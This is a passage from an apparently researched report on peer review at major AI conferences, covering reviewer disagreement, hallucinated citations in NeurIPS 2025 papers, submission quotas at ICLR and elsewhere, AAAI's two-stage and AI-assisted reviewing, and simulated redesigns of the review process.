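A fourth review would raise the correlation from 0.55 to 0.62. The good paper's chance of acceptance would rise from 53% to 56%, and the average paper's would fall from 15% to 13%. This would take 21,575 additional reviews, and a second committee would then agree with about 220 more of the 5,290 acceptances.

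Even this assumes that the additional reviewers are as good as the others. If the fourth reviewer's noise had a variance above 5.7, or 2.3 times the usual, including that score in a simple average would make the average less accurate. An AC can give a weak review less weight only if they recognise that it is weak.

The model may also overstate the benefit, because reviewers of the same paper are not fully independent. Cortes and Lawrence also estimated the noise from how much the scores within each paper varied. They found that quality and individual opinion contributed almost equally, with variances of 1.28 and 1.27, so *v* is only about 1 on the scale used here. With three reviews, the committees' averages should then have had a correlation of 0.75, but the measured correlation was 0.55.

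The two estimates are consistent if reviewers on the same committee partly share their errors, for instance because they read each other's reviews or the software picked people with similar views. More reviews from that committee would not average out a shared error. If shared errors explain the whole gap between the estimates, a fourth review would raise the correlation only from 0.55 to 0.59.

The 2021 experiment gives some support to this explanation. The correlation between the committees was 0.575 when authors first saw their reviews and 0.586 after rebuttals and discussions. Discussion hardly brought the two committees closer together, though it may have increased agreement among reviewers on the same committee.

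### Whether growth made decisions more arbitrary

NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions in 2021 as in 2014, yet the committees disagreed slightly less. Beygelzimer and colleagues found "no evidence that the review process has become noisier with increasing scale", contrary to what many researchers had believed.

Because the 2014 sample was small, the measured fall in disagreement of 2.9 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The data are therefore compatible with an increase in disagreement of up to about 4 points, but not with a much larger one.

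There is also no sign that each review became noisier while additional reviews made up for it. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, counted the public reviews from NeurIPS 2021 and found an average of 3.9 per paper. With the correlation of 0.586, the model gives a *v* of about 2.7 for that year. The 2014 figure of 2.45 is lower, but it assumes exactly three reviews per paper. The conference collected around 6,000 scores in 2014, or 3.6 per paper, which would raise that year's *v* to about 2.9.

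Neither experiment is direct evidence about 2025. By then the main track had more than doubled in size again, thousands of its reviewers were new, LLMs had come into use, and NeurIPS had changed how it matched papers to reviewers. Any of these could have changed the amount of noise.

The nearest evidence for later years comes from ICLR, where Huang estimated how often two committees would have disagreed from 2017 to 2025, using 134,912 public reviews of 36,113 papers. Huang separated differences between papers from differences between reviewers of the same paper, then simulated two new committees for each paper. Estimated disagreement was 20% to 25%, with no clear upward trend, although submissions had grown 24-fold.

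When Huang held the number of reviews at two per paper, disagreement rose by 0.6 points a year. Including withdrawn papers removed about two-thirds of that rise, so the rise came largely from changes in which papers stayed until the decision.

The method probably overestimates consistency. When Huang compared it with the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it estimated 21.9% disagreement, while the real committees had disagreed on 26.6% of papers. One reason is that ICLR publishes only the scores from after the discussion. If reviewers have talked each other into agreement, the method wrongly counts that agreement as a clear difference in quality. The data also end before ICLR's jump in submissions in 2026.

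NeurIPS could measure the current noise in its decisions with a modest amount of extra reviewing. The precision of the result depends on how many papers are duplicated, and hardly at all on the size of the conference. Duplicating 1,000 papers in 2025 would have required 3,000 additional reviews, less than 5% of the total, and would have given a slightly more precise result than the 2021 experiment, which added about 10% to the committee's workload.

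### Agreement and correctness

Two committees can agree on which papers to accept and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if both accepted the papers with the longest reference lists, their decisions would be perfectly consistent but worthless. They add that some inconsistency can be useful, because a type of paper that one committee misjudges may do better with the next.

Cortes and Lawrence tested whether the 2014 reviewers had chosen well by checking how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but clear (0.22). They concluded that reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones.

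The comparison is somewhat unfair to reviewers. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, so there is little variation in the scores to correlate with anything. Papers on popular topics also tend to get more citations, and a proof can be correct and important to a small field without getting many. Still, one rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Reviewers' confidence predicted the citations of accepted papers better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. The two committees consisted of different people, but their confidence in the same paper had a correlation of 0.39, so reviewers' personalities cannot fully explain how confident they are. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers, which are also easier to cite.

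Some disagreements in 2021 arose simply because one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other missed. The experiment could not reveal problems that both committees missed, because both then accepted the paper.

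## Errors that passed review

Some problems that every reviewer missed are found after publication, and references to nonexistent works are the easiest to confirm. In January 2026, the detection company GPTZero reported that it had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 main-track papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed 100 hallucinated citations.

*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 hallucinated citations. Its text and table both give 51 affected papers, but the table's heading gives 53, the number Goldman (2026) repeated for Fortune in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. Either number is about 1.1% of the papers scanned. The true total is probably higher, because GPTZero writes that it found hundreds of such citations and published 100 that it had confirmed.

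### How GPTZero checked the references

GPTZero's software searches the open web and academic databases for each reference and compares the authors, title, place of publication and link. It flags a reference if it finds no match or only a partial one. A flagged reference can still be real, since an archival document or unpublished work may not appear online. For the NeurIPS papers, a member of the company's machine-learning team then checked every flagged citation by hand.

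GPTZero says that its tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations but raises false alarms more often than it misses errors, so the result depends on checks by the company's staff. The staff can confirm that a paper doesn't exist more easily than they can show that an LLM invented it. GPTZero counts errors that LLMs often make and people rarely do, such as merging the titles of two real papers or adding co-authors who had no part in the work. It doesn't count spelling mistakes or dead links.

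GPTZero sells the tool and uses the report to advertise it. But it published every citation with a comment on what was wrong, so anyone can check the list.

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 citations by their main fault:

- 66 appeared to be wholly invented. One cites "John Smith and Jane Doe" for an article on avatars in a real engineering journal, with a web address and identifier that are both fake.
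- 27 mixed real and false details. One names a real paper on testing LLMs' reasoning, but leaves out two of its authors, adds someone else and gives the wrong conference.
- 4 carried a working identifier that leads to a different paper.
- 2 contained unfilled placeholders, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname".
- 1 had a plausible title that matched no real work.

Ansari did the sorting alone, so the exact split is uncertain. Most affected papers had one or two bad references, but one paper had 13.

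Ansari also found one of the invented references in a 2024 preprint. Its title is so close to the NeurIPS paper's that the preprint is almost certainly an earlier version of that paper. Ansari suggests that an LLM learned the reference from the preprint and repeated it to the NeurIPS authors, but they more likely carried it over from their own earlier version.

### The board's reply

The NeurIPS board told Fortune that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of LLMs, the content of those papers was "not necessarily invalidated". It gave the example of authors who ask an LLM for a formatted reference based on a partial description of a real paper.

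At least one of the 100 citations GPTZero flagged seems to be a garbled version of a real one. It appeared in a paper on automated scientific discovery, whose authors told GPTZero that something had gone wrong when they generated the reference, and supplied the correct one. The correct reference has the same first author but a different title and different co-authors. GPTZero had found no match for the false one, so some of the other citations that appear invented may also be garbled versions of real papers.

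In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, Jessica (2026) rejects the board's defence. Authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so Jessica considers an invented reference to be invented evidence, no better than a made-up experimental result. Machine-learning researchers know that LLMs invent references, and Jessica argues that if they don't check the output, getting the facts right is evidently not a priority for them.

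The post also describes a friend who gave an LLM a complete and correct reference list shortly before a deadline and asked it only to change the formatting. The LLM added a paper that did not exist and listed the friend among its authors. The story supports both sides, because the mistake was innocent but nobody read the list before submitting it.

The board is right that one false reference does not make a proof wrong, but an invented reference can be a sign of other problems. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the rate of hallucinated citations was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, although the moderators do not systematically check references. This link may be weaker among papers that have already passed review at NeurIPS. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review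 at top AI conference* points out that GPTZero did not look for factual errors in the papers' content.

GPTZero writes that NeurIPS's policy makes hallucinated citations grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance. NeurIPS does not appear to have announced a correction or withdrawal of any of the 51 papers.

### Whether overload let them through

GPTZero attributes the errors it found to reviewers having too many submissions to handle. The board says it told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, but the review form did not ask whether the cited works exist, and few reviewers seem to check. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 94 researchers. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one.

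Checking references by hand is slow and would rarely turn up a hallucinated one. The conference papers in *GhostCite* have 39 references on average. At one minute each, a reviewer would need 39 minutes per paper, adding about a third to a two-hour review. If 1.1% of submissions had a hallucinated citation, a reviewer with three papers would have about a 3% chance of being assigned at least one of those submissions.

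Reviewers might therefore skip this check even if they had half as many papers to review. The average load per reviewer fell slightly in 2025, so a heavier load cannot explain the errors, but a drop in reviewers' experience might.

Reviewers may never have seen some of the citations, because GPTZero scanned published papers and NeurIPS authors prepare the final version after acceptance. Finding out how many errors reviewers missed would require comparing the final versions with the submitted ones.

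### The count over six years

GPTZero did not publish a comparable count for an earlier NeurIPS. The closest is a study by Xu and colleagues of 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025, including 20,387 from NeurIPS.

Researchers used software to look up each reference in academic databases and then on the web. The software flagged a reference if it found no title that was at least 90% similar. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking the 2,530 flagged references. They confirmed that 739 of them, in 604 papers, were invalid. Most of the invalid references could not be traced, and the rest had seriously wrong details.

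From 2020 to 2024 the number of papers doubled, from 6,118 to 12,236, but the share with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98%. In 2025 the number of papers rose by only 19%, but the share jumped to 1.61%. At the earlier average rate of 0.89%, about 105 fewer papers would have been affected.

Volume alone is unlikely to explain this pattern. A change in how authors prepare references fits better. The researchers suggest that AI agents able to write whole sections with little supervision were responsible, but acknowledge that the timing does not prove it. The yearly rates combine all eight conferences, and the only figure for NeurIPS alone is a six-year average of 1.51%, which does not show when its rate rose.

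The earlier years also show that bad references existed before LLMs. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a well-known paper on image recognition, probably because OpenReview's citation button supplied it. The count is too low in another respect, because the software compared only titles and so accepted real titles with invented authors. GPTZero would have flagged those references.

False references have become more common in preprints, which have not been through peer review. Zhao and colleagues tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to real titles. They treated the share that failed to match before LLMs were widely used as the normal error rate, and attributed the later excess to LLMs. The excess rose most steeply from mid-2024 and reached 0.39% of references in arXiv preprints by August 2025. More false references were therefore reaching reviewers.

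At the same rate, the 4,841 NeurIPS papers that GPTZero scanned would contain about 740 hallucinated citations. This comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the company's statement that it found hundreds.

Biology journals also miss most hallucinated citations, even though they don't have to review everything by one annual deadline. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to publication and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained. Reviewers generally seem not to check references, whether or not submissions to their venue have doubled.

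Smaller and neighbouring fields have seen similar increases in hallucinated references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three computational-linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed hallucinated references at SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

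### Mistakes in the research itself

In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers, including 500 from NeurIPS 2021 to 2025. One LLM searched each paper for errors such as faulty derivations, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. A second removed likely false alarms and marked mistakes that might affect the results or seriously confuse readers. The researchers told both to ignore matters of judgment, such as novelty and experimental design.

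The checker found an average of 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Over the whole period, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers had at least one potentially serious mistake. In a 2023 paper on recommender systems, for example, the authors assumed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite, which is false. The checker classified this mistake as minor, but the human reviewer considered it serious. In one ICLR 2020 paper, an error invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

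To test the checker, the researchers themselves examined 316 of its flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates hold for NeurIPS 2025, the real average is

5.9 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 8.2 mistakes per paper.

No one outside the team verified the flags, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Still, false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole trend, because if the number of real mistakes had stayed at its 2021 level, the share of correct flags would have had to fall from 83% to about 54% by 2025.

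Longer files could also explain the increase in mistakes, because NeurIPS only began to require appendices in the main file in 2024 and 2025. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on the first ten pages of each paper. Both the number of mistakes and the share of papers with a potentially serious mistake still rose.

Bianchi and colleagues point out that mistakes increased as the field grew, but they do not test whether growth was the cause. A comparison of the two conferences gives little support for a simple link:

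| Conference | Mistakes per paper | Average rise per year | Growth in submissions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2021 to 2025 | 3.8 to 5.9 | 12% | 24% |
| ICLR, 2018 to 2025 | 4.1 to 5.2 | 3.5% | 42% |

ICLR grew faster, but its number of mistakes per paper rose more slowly. The comparison covers different periods, and two conferences are too few to rule out an effect of submission volume. The counts also don't show whether authors made more mistakes or reviewers caught fewer. Most of the mistakes were minor, and a reviewer might reasonably ignore them. In an experiment before the 2025 surge, only one of 79 reviews identified a planted error, which shows that reviewers were already missing serious flaws.

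The checker costs less than 50 cents per paper. Running it on the 51 papers with hallucinated citations and 51 similar papers without them would cost about $50 and would test the board's claim that the content of papers with such citations may be sound.

### Automated reference checks

Conferences have since begun to check references with software. At ICLR 2026, area chairs examined the flagged references and the program chairs checked them again, according to Meiklejohn. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference. GPTZero's chief executive told Fortune that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions.

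Reviewers for the computational-linguistics conference ACL 2026 spotted many non-existent references, and the organisers desk-rejected the submissions that contained them. An automated check of the final versions of accepted papers then found more than 100 others with such references. Program chairs and senior area chairs confirmed each flag by hand, and ACL withdrew the acceptances. The authors have to go through the normal resubmission process.

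ACL treated invented references the same whether a person or an LLM had produced them, so it did not have to prove how each one arose. Its decision was much stricter than the NeurIPS board's response, but also easier to carry out because the papers had not yet appeared in the proceedings.

A person needs to check the references that software flags. Of the 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues' software flagged, 51% were real papers and another 19% were websites or other non-academic sources. Only 29% were invalid, so a conference that rejected papers based on the software's results alone would mostly punish innocent authors. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) traces such errors to how well the software extracts references from the file, what its databases cover and how it matches titles.

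Even an imperfect check saves a lot of work. If each of the 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 had 39 references, there would be about 840,000 in total. At the flag rate in *GhostCite*, people would have to look at fewer than 1,000 of them. Submissions probably have more bad references than accepted papers, but the number should still be manageable.

Asking a chatbot whether a reference is valid is a poor substitute for searching a database. When Xu and colleagues gave 13 LLMs from 2024 and 2025 50 valid and 50 invalid references, the models judged 38% of them correctly on average, which is worse than guessing. Newer models may do better.

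### arXiv's penalties

In May 2026 arXiv announced penalties for authors who post unchecked LLM output. Thomas Dietterich of arXiv said such output means "we can't trust anything in the paper" (FlowingData, 2026). arXiv will ban these authors for a year and then accept their papers only after a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

The rule requires "incontrovertible evidence" that authors did not check the text. Hallucinated references count, as do leftover LLM comments. 404 Media quotes one example, a note to replace a table's illustrative data with real experimental numbers. A reference to "Firstname Lastname" would probably qualify, but a real paper cited with a slightly wrong title should not.

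arXiv treats one clear sign of carelessness as a reason to distrust the whole paper, which is close to the argument against the NeurIPS board. The penalty is heavy in machine learning, where researchers rely on preprints to share results before a conference decides. It also affects co-authors who may not have written the reference list.

*Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations got past arXiv's moderators before the ban. Unless arXiv checks references systematically, most careless authors can expect to escape the penalty. The requirement of prior acceptance also relies on conferences to check references, which NeurIPS reviewers evidently did not do in 2025.

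## Limits on submissions and redesigns of review

Conference organisers can send fewer papers to reviewers, reduce how much human reading each paper gets, or change when and where papers are judged. Submission limits, two-stage review, AI-written reviews and rolling review are all in use somewhere. A less demanding process that starts with short summaries has only been simulated, and a network of regional conferences has only been proposed.

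### The two quotas at ICLR 2027

In its author guidelines for 2027, ICLR introduced two quotas:

- No author may appear on more than 20 papers.
- No author may appear on more than one paper that has no eligible reciprocal reviewer among its authors.

An author becomes eligible with one accepted paper at any of 25 listed conferences and journals. Two students with no publications who write three papers together can therefore submit only one. If their supervisor has published at ICML and co-authored all three, they can submit all three.

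At abstract registration, ICLR warns authors who have exceeded a submission quota. If the extra papers are still there at the full-paper deadline, the organisers reject papers at random until every author is within the limits.

The cap of 20 affects very few people, since fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors exceeded it in 2026. About 70,000 people submitted nearly 26,000 papers to AAAI-26. If ICLR had the same ratio of authors to submissions, 0.2% of its authors would be about 105 people. If they averaged 25 papers each, the cap would remove at most 525 submissions, or 2.7% of the total.

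ICLR's chairs consider 20 papers per author more than is reasonable, and wrote in a September 2026 post that they could have defended a much lower cap. They kept it at 20 because junior researchers often can't control which papers the head of their group joins. With a cap of five, a student could lose a paper because a supervisor was an author on six. The chairs want the cap to stop mass submissions of poor papers and large-scale evasion of the newcomer rule. Without it, one eligible researcher could add their name to a hundred papers by newcomers.

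The newcomer rule affects more papers. A fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, and about 40% of those had an author with more than one such paper. That is 8% of all submissions, or about 1,560 papers. If each of these authors had two such papers, the rule would have removed half of them, about 4% of all submissions. The share would be higher if some authors had more than two, and lower if some found an eligible co-author.

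ICLR also relies on publicity, revealing every submission's authors at the end of the process, even if the paper was rejected or withdrawn. The chairs argue that people who ask for a reviewer's time should be willing to put their names to the paper. NeurIPS reveals rejected papers only if their authors agree, so a weak submission there poses little risk to its authors' reputations.

### What the chairs concede

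ICLR's chairs acknowledge that the newcomer rule lets eligible researchers offer "gift authorships" by adding their names to work they didn't contribute to. The chairs are watching for this and ask people to report it. But a gift author is hard to tell apart from a supervisor who gave a little advice, and the incentive is strong because one extra name can free a newcomer from the limit.

The rule also treats some experienced researchers as newcomers. The chairs mention interdisciplinary researchers who have published outside the listed venues. The list has no statistics journals except those in machine learning, so a professor who publishes only in the *Annals of Statistics* counts as new. NeurIPS is presenting eight papers from that journal at its 2026 meeting.

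The chairs believe the burden on everyone else would be worse without the limits. They plan to share data on the results, and ICLR is due to announce its decisions on 9 December 2026. Even with the limits, the provisional count is around 60,000 submissions, though it might have been higher without them.

### Limits elsewhere

CVPR has capped submissions at 25 per author since 2026. For 2027, it added a one-paper rule like ICLR's, but with a different list of venues. CVPR's list includes the main computer-graphics conferences but not the computational linguistics ones, while ICLR's list does the reverse. A graphics researcher can therefore count as established at CVPR but new at ICLR.

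For 2027, AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, allows 12 papers per author, but only three for anyone without an accepted paper at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS or AISTATS. Three papers give a new doctoral student more room than ICLR's one. However, the AISTATS limit applies regardless of co-authors, so a student in a productive group can't avoid it by working with a senior colleague or adding one as a gift author.

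arXiv has limited submissions too, although it only posts preprints and does not send them to reviewers. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced that limits would apply to all submitters from 1 October 2026. Gooding (2026) gives the limit as two submissions a month. arXiv had received 40,363 papers in September, compared with 20,569 two years earlier, and those papers led to almost 9,000 support requests. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

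The NeurIPS 2026 main track handbook sets no such cap on papers per person. It does forbid "thin slicing", in which authors split one piece of work into several very similar papers, and the organisers may reject all of them. NeurIPS does not appear to have announced a cap for 2027.

NeurIPS has limited workshop proposals, however. In 2026 it allowed at most eight organisers per workshop and two proposals per organiser. There were only five violations among 477 proposals. This suggests that people follow a clear numerical limit, though organisers had less reason to evade this one than students have to evade a limit on papers.

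Limits at other conferences could increase the load at NeurIPS. A newcomer with four finished papers in September can send one to ICLR and keep the other three for NeurIPS in May. This would reduce the reviewing load at ICLR without reducing it across the field.

### Submission fees

A submission fee charges authors for each additional paper without capping how many they can submit. IJCAI, another large AI conference, charged $100 per submission in 2026 but waived the fee for a paper if none of its authors had another submission. The fee's effect can't be separated from the effects of other changes after only one year.

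A $100 submission fee would have raised about $2.2 million from the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025, or $33 for each of three reviews per paper. The money could pay for free registrations or professional staff, but the fee would probably deter few of the authors whom organisers worry about. Algoverse's students already pay far more than that for help in producing a conference paper, and a large laboratory would hardly notice it. The fee might matter to an unfunded student, unless the conference waived it for a first paper.

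### The case against limits

Chen, Duan and colleagues argue in *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* that a cap leaves the causes of the growth in place, calling it "an administrative patch on a cultural wound". Universities and employers would still expect publications, and researchers would only have to choose more carefully where to send them. They also warn that caps could hurt junior researchers who need to build a record, and productive laboratories that work on several topics at once. A cap of 20 is too high to affect many junior researchers, so the concern about them applies better to the newcomer rules.

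Arbuzov and colleagues tested the newcomer rule in a simulation. They gave each simulated author an ability that partly predicts the quality of their papers. They then ran three conferences in a row, so that some authors gained an acceptance, before applying different limits. They did not simulate the caps of 20 and 25 because these affect so few people.

| Limit | Papers submitted | Reviewing hours per paper written | Best 3% of papers accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors |
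|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.0 | 91% | |
| ICLR's newcomer rule | 96.4% | 5.8 | 89% | 76% |
| At least one author with a past acceptance | 90.2% | 5.4 | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 75.6% | 4.5 | 89% | 29% |

In the simulation, ICLR's rule cuts reviewing hours by about 4%, close to the estimate from ICLR's own figures. It mostly affects authors new to the field, who make up only 29% of the simulated authors. The rule also doesn't help the conference select better papers. Past acceptances came from the same noisy process, so they are weak evidence about an author, and the blocked papers are as good as the others.

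That last result depends on the simulation's assumption that newcomers have the same range of ability as everyone else, which ICLR's data contradict. At ICLR 2026, roughly 15% of reviewed papers without a committee member among their authors were accepted, against 30% of other papers. With the noise that Arbuzov and colleagues assume, that gap implies a difference in quality of about 0.7 standard deviations. Reviewers may partly be reacting to inexperienced writing, but the difference in quality is unlikely to be zero. The rule therefore probably blocks weaker papers than the simulation suggests.

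The rule may also save more time in future, because ICLR expects papers without a qualified reviewer to become much more common. The simulation gives more convincing evidence about whom the rule harms. By definition it affects newcomers, and it blocks their good papers along with the bad ones.

### Authors who rank their own papers

Having lead authors submit only their two best papers, as in the last row of the table, saves the most time. It also keeps about 6% of the best papers from being submitted, because some authors have three or more good ones. The result assumes that authors judge their own papers better than a reviewer does. In the model, an author's rating correlates with quality at 0.71, compared with 0.54 for one full review.

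If authors know which of their papers are best, a conference could use that knowledge without limiting how many they submit. The statistician Weijie Su proposed the isotonic mechanism, in which authors rank their own submissions and the organisers adjust the review scores to follow each author's ranking while keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible.

Suppose an author ranks Paper A first, B second and C third, but reviewers give them 4.0, 4.6 and 3.0. The scores reverse the author's order for A and B, so the method replaces both scores with their average, 4.3. C keeps its 3.0. The total stays at 11.6, so authors cannot raise all their scores by praising their own work.

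In a 2023 experiment, ICML asked authors who had submitted several papers to rank them by quality, but it didn't use the rankings in its decisions. Area chairs could use such rankings to spot papers that reviewers may have misjudged, without needing additional reviews. The method doesn't help with authors who submit only one paper, and co-authors may disagree about the order. If rankings counted towards acceptance, an author might put a student's paper first because the student needs to graduate.

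### Two-stage review at AAAI

AAAI reduces reviewers' workload by rejecting some papers after two reviews. According to the AAAI-26 reviewer instructions, the first phase ran from 12 August to 1 September 2025, and AAAI was due to send rejections on 15 September. The remaining papers went to a second phase with more reviews, a reply from the authors and a discussion.

Jenkins and Taylor (2026) write in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* that every paper received at least two human reviews, and every paper in the second phase at least three. If half the papers advanced and each of those got a third review, the average would be 2.5 reviews per paper instead of 3. For NeurIPS 2025, this would have meant about 10,800 fewer reviews, a sixth of the total.

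The noise model used for the NeurIPS experiments suggests that cutting the lower half of submissions after two reviews would exclude few good papers that would otherwise be accepted. A paper better than 84% of submissions has about an 18% chance of being cut at that stage. But only about one in twenty of such papers that are cut would have received the extraordinary third review they needed to be accepted. The paper's overall chance of acceptance would therefore fall by only about one percentage point.

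When AAAI rejects a paper early, its authors first see the reviews with the rejection and can't reply, even to correct a reviewer who misread a table. But they learn the result about five weeks after reviewing starts and can then submit elsewhere. NeurIPS authors whose paper has no realistic chance wait until September.

Even with two-stage review, AAAI needed more than 28,000 committee members for 2026, nearly three times as many as the year before. Jenkins and Taylor say they also received more email than they had expected. Authors sent some questions thousands of times, and a staged process does not reduce the work of answering them.

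### The AI reviews at AAAI-26

AAAI also gave every main-track paper in full review a clearly labelled AI-written review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that their system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. OpenAI donated the computing power.

The software first converted each PDF into plain text. An LLM then examined the paper in five steps:

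1. **Story:** whether the problem and the argument make sense.
2. **Presentation:** whether the paper is clear.
3. **Evaluations:** whether the experiments support the claims. The LLM could run code to check.
4. **Correctness:** whether the mathematics and algorithms are right, again with code.
5. **Significance:** how the paper compares with earlier work, which the LLM could search for online.

The LLM combined its findings into a review, then criticised and revised the draft. Another automated check flagged reviews with problems such as revealing the authors' identities, and people inspected those reviews. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer, and only people decided which papers advanced.

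Biswas and colleagues invited authors and committee members to rate the AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. These are the differences that the study reports in its text:

| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Finding technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | +0.61 |
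| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have had trouble noticing, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have raised. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. Other commenters found the reviews too long.

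The ratings warrant some caution because few people took part. Authors submitted only 575 responses about AI reviews, at a conference with about 70,000 authors. They also supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors judge criticism of their work more harshly than committee members do, the pooled comparison favours the AI. This can't explain the whole result, since authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. But authors may have been more generous towards AI reviews because these made no recommendation and so couldn't be blamed for a rejection.

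### Planted errors and unchanged decisions

The team also planted errors in 783 copies of papers from the previous year's AAAI conference and tested the system on them. The complete system found 63.9% of the errors, compared with 42.9% for a single request to an LLM for a review. Performance was best on correctness, at 76.4%, and worst on significance, at 44.8%, which fits the complaints in the survey.

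These rates are far above the one in 79 human reviews that identified a planted flaw in an earlier experiment, but the numbers are not directly comparable because the errors were different. In the newer test, one LLM created the errors and another judged whether the reviews had found them, which may make the test easier for an AI reviewer. The test also did not count false criticisms.

The pilot shows that a conference can produce AI reviews cheaply and that many people find them useful. But because every paper got one, there was no comparison group to test whether they improved decisions. Only 13.8% of committee members said that the AI review had changed their evaluation. The pilot also didn't save reviewers time, because it gave them another long document to read. To reduce the workload, a conference would have to let the AI replace a human review or take over some of the checking, such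 as the derivations and tables that people often skip.

Biswas also leads the LLM experiment at NeurIPS 2026, according to NeurIPS. Reviewers get LLM help on a random selection of papers, which allows the comparison between assisted and unassisted reviewing that AAAI could not make.

Other conferences give AI more limited tasks. CVPR plans to use approved LLM tools at several stages in 2027, but won't let them assign scores or make decisions. Authors can't opt out. ACL has tried software that looks for weaknesses in reviews. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* stresses that a flagged review is not necessarily a bad one.

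NeurIPS has offered authors feedback from Google's Paper Assistant Tool. The feedback is kept separate from peer review, so reviewers and chairs cannot see it. If authors fix an error before submitting, reviewers don't have to find it. But authors may also use the feedback to make a weak paper look stronger.

### Short summaries before full reviews

Arbuzov and colleagues propose a larger change, in which most papers never get a full human review. They call the design a staged funnel. For every 1,000 submissions, it would work like this:

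| Stage | Papers entering | Papers left | Human work | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI check | 1,000 | 800 | None | 0 |
| Ranking of summaries | 800 | 300 | 1,600 rankings, one hour each | 1,600 |
| Full reviews | 300 | 245 | 900 reviews, two hours each | 1,800 |

An AI first rejects papers that are badly written or contain basic reasoning errors. It then drafts a summary of each remaining paper, covering the problem, idea, claimed result and evidence. The authors spend about half an hour correcting the summary.

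Each submission also names one author who must read for the conference, with no minimum experience. These readers rank random sets of ten summaries from best to worst, and twenty readers rank each summary. The top 300 papers then get three full reviews each, which check whether the paper delivers what its summary claims. The final ranking combines both stages and gives most of the weight to the summary rankings.

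The total is 3,400 hours, or 3.4 per submission. Three two-hour reviews of every paper take 6. For the 30,709 submissions of NeurIPS 2026, the simulated saving is about 80,000 hours. (The authors' half hour on each summary is not included and would take back up to a fifth of it.)

The simulation also predicts better decisions. A paper that ranks between the top 3% and the top 10% in quality would have a 95.5% chance of acceptance, compared with 74% today. Under the present system, a conference would need about 15 full reviews per paper to do as well. Papers in the bottom half would be accepted 0.3% of the time instead of 5%.

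### What the simulation assumes

The predicted gain comes from averaging 20 quick judgments instead of three slow ones. In the main simulation, a reader who spends six minutes on a summary judges the paper as accurately as a reviewer who spends two hours on the full text. Nobody has measured whether this is true. Arbuzov and colleagues make the same assumption about the AI check, and they assume that readers without any required experience are as good as today's reviewers. They then tested what happens if these assumptions are wrong:

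| Process | Papers in the top 3–10% accepted | Accepted papers that a second run would accept again |
|---|---|---|
| Three full reviews, as today | 74% | 50.5% |
| Staged, with the main assumptions | 95.5% | 72.6% |
| Staged, summary rankings three times as noisy | 85.8% | 60.4% |
| Staged, all human judgments twice as noisy | 90.0% | 64.9% |
| Staged, all human judgments six times as noisy | 74.2% | 50.5% |
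| Staged, readers share some of their errors | 81.5% | 56.5% |

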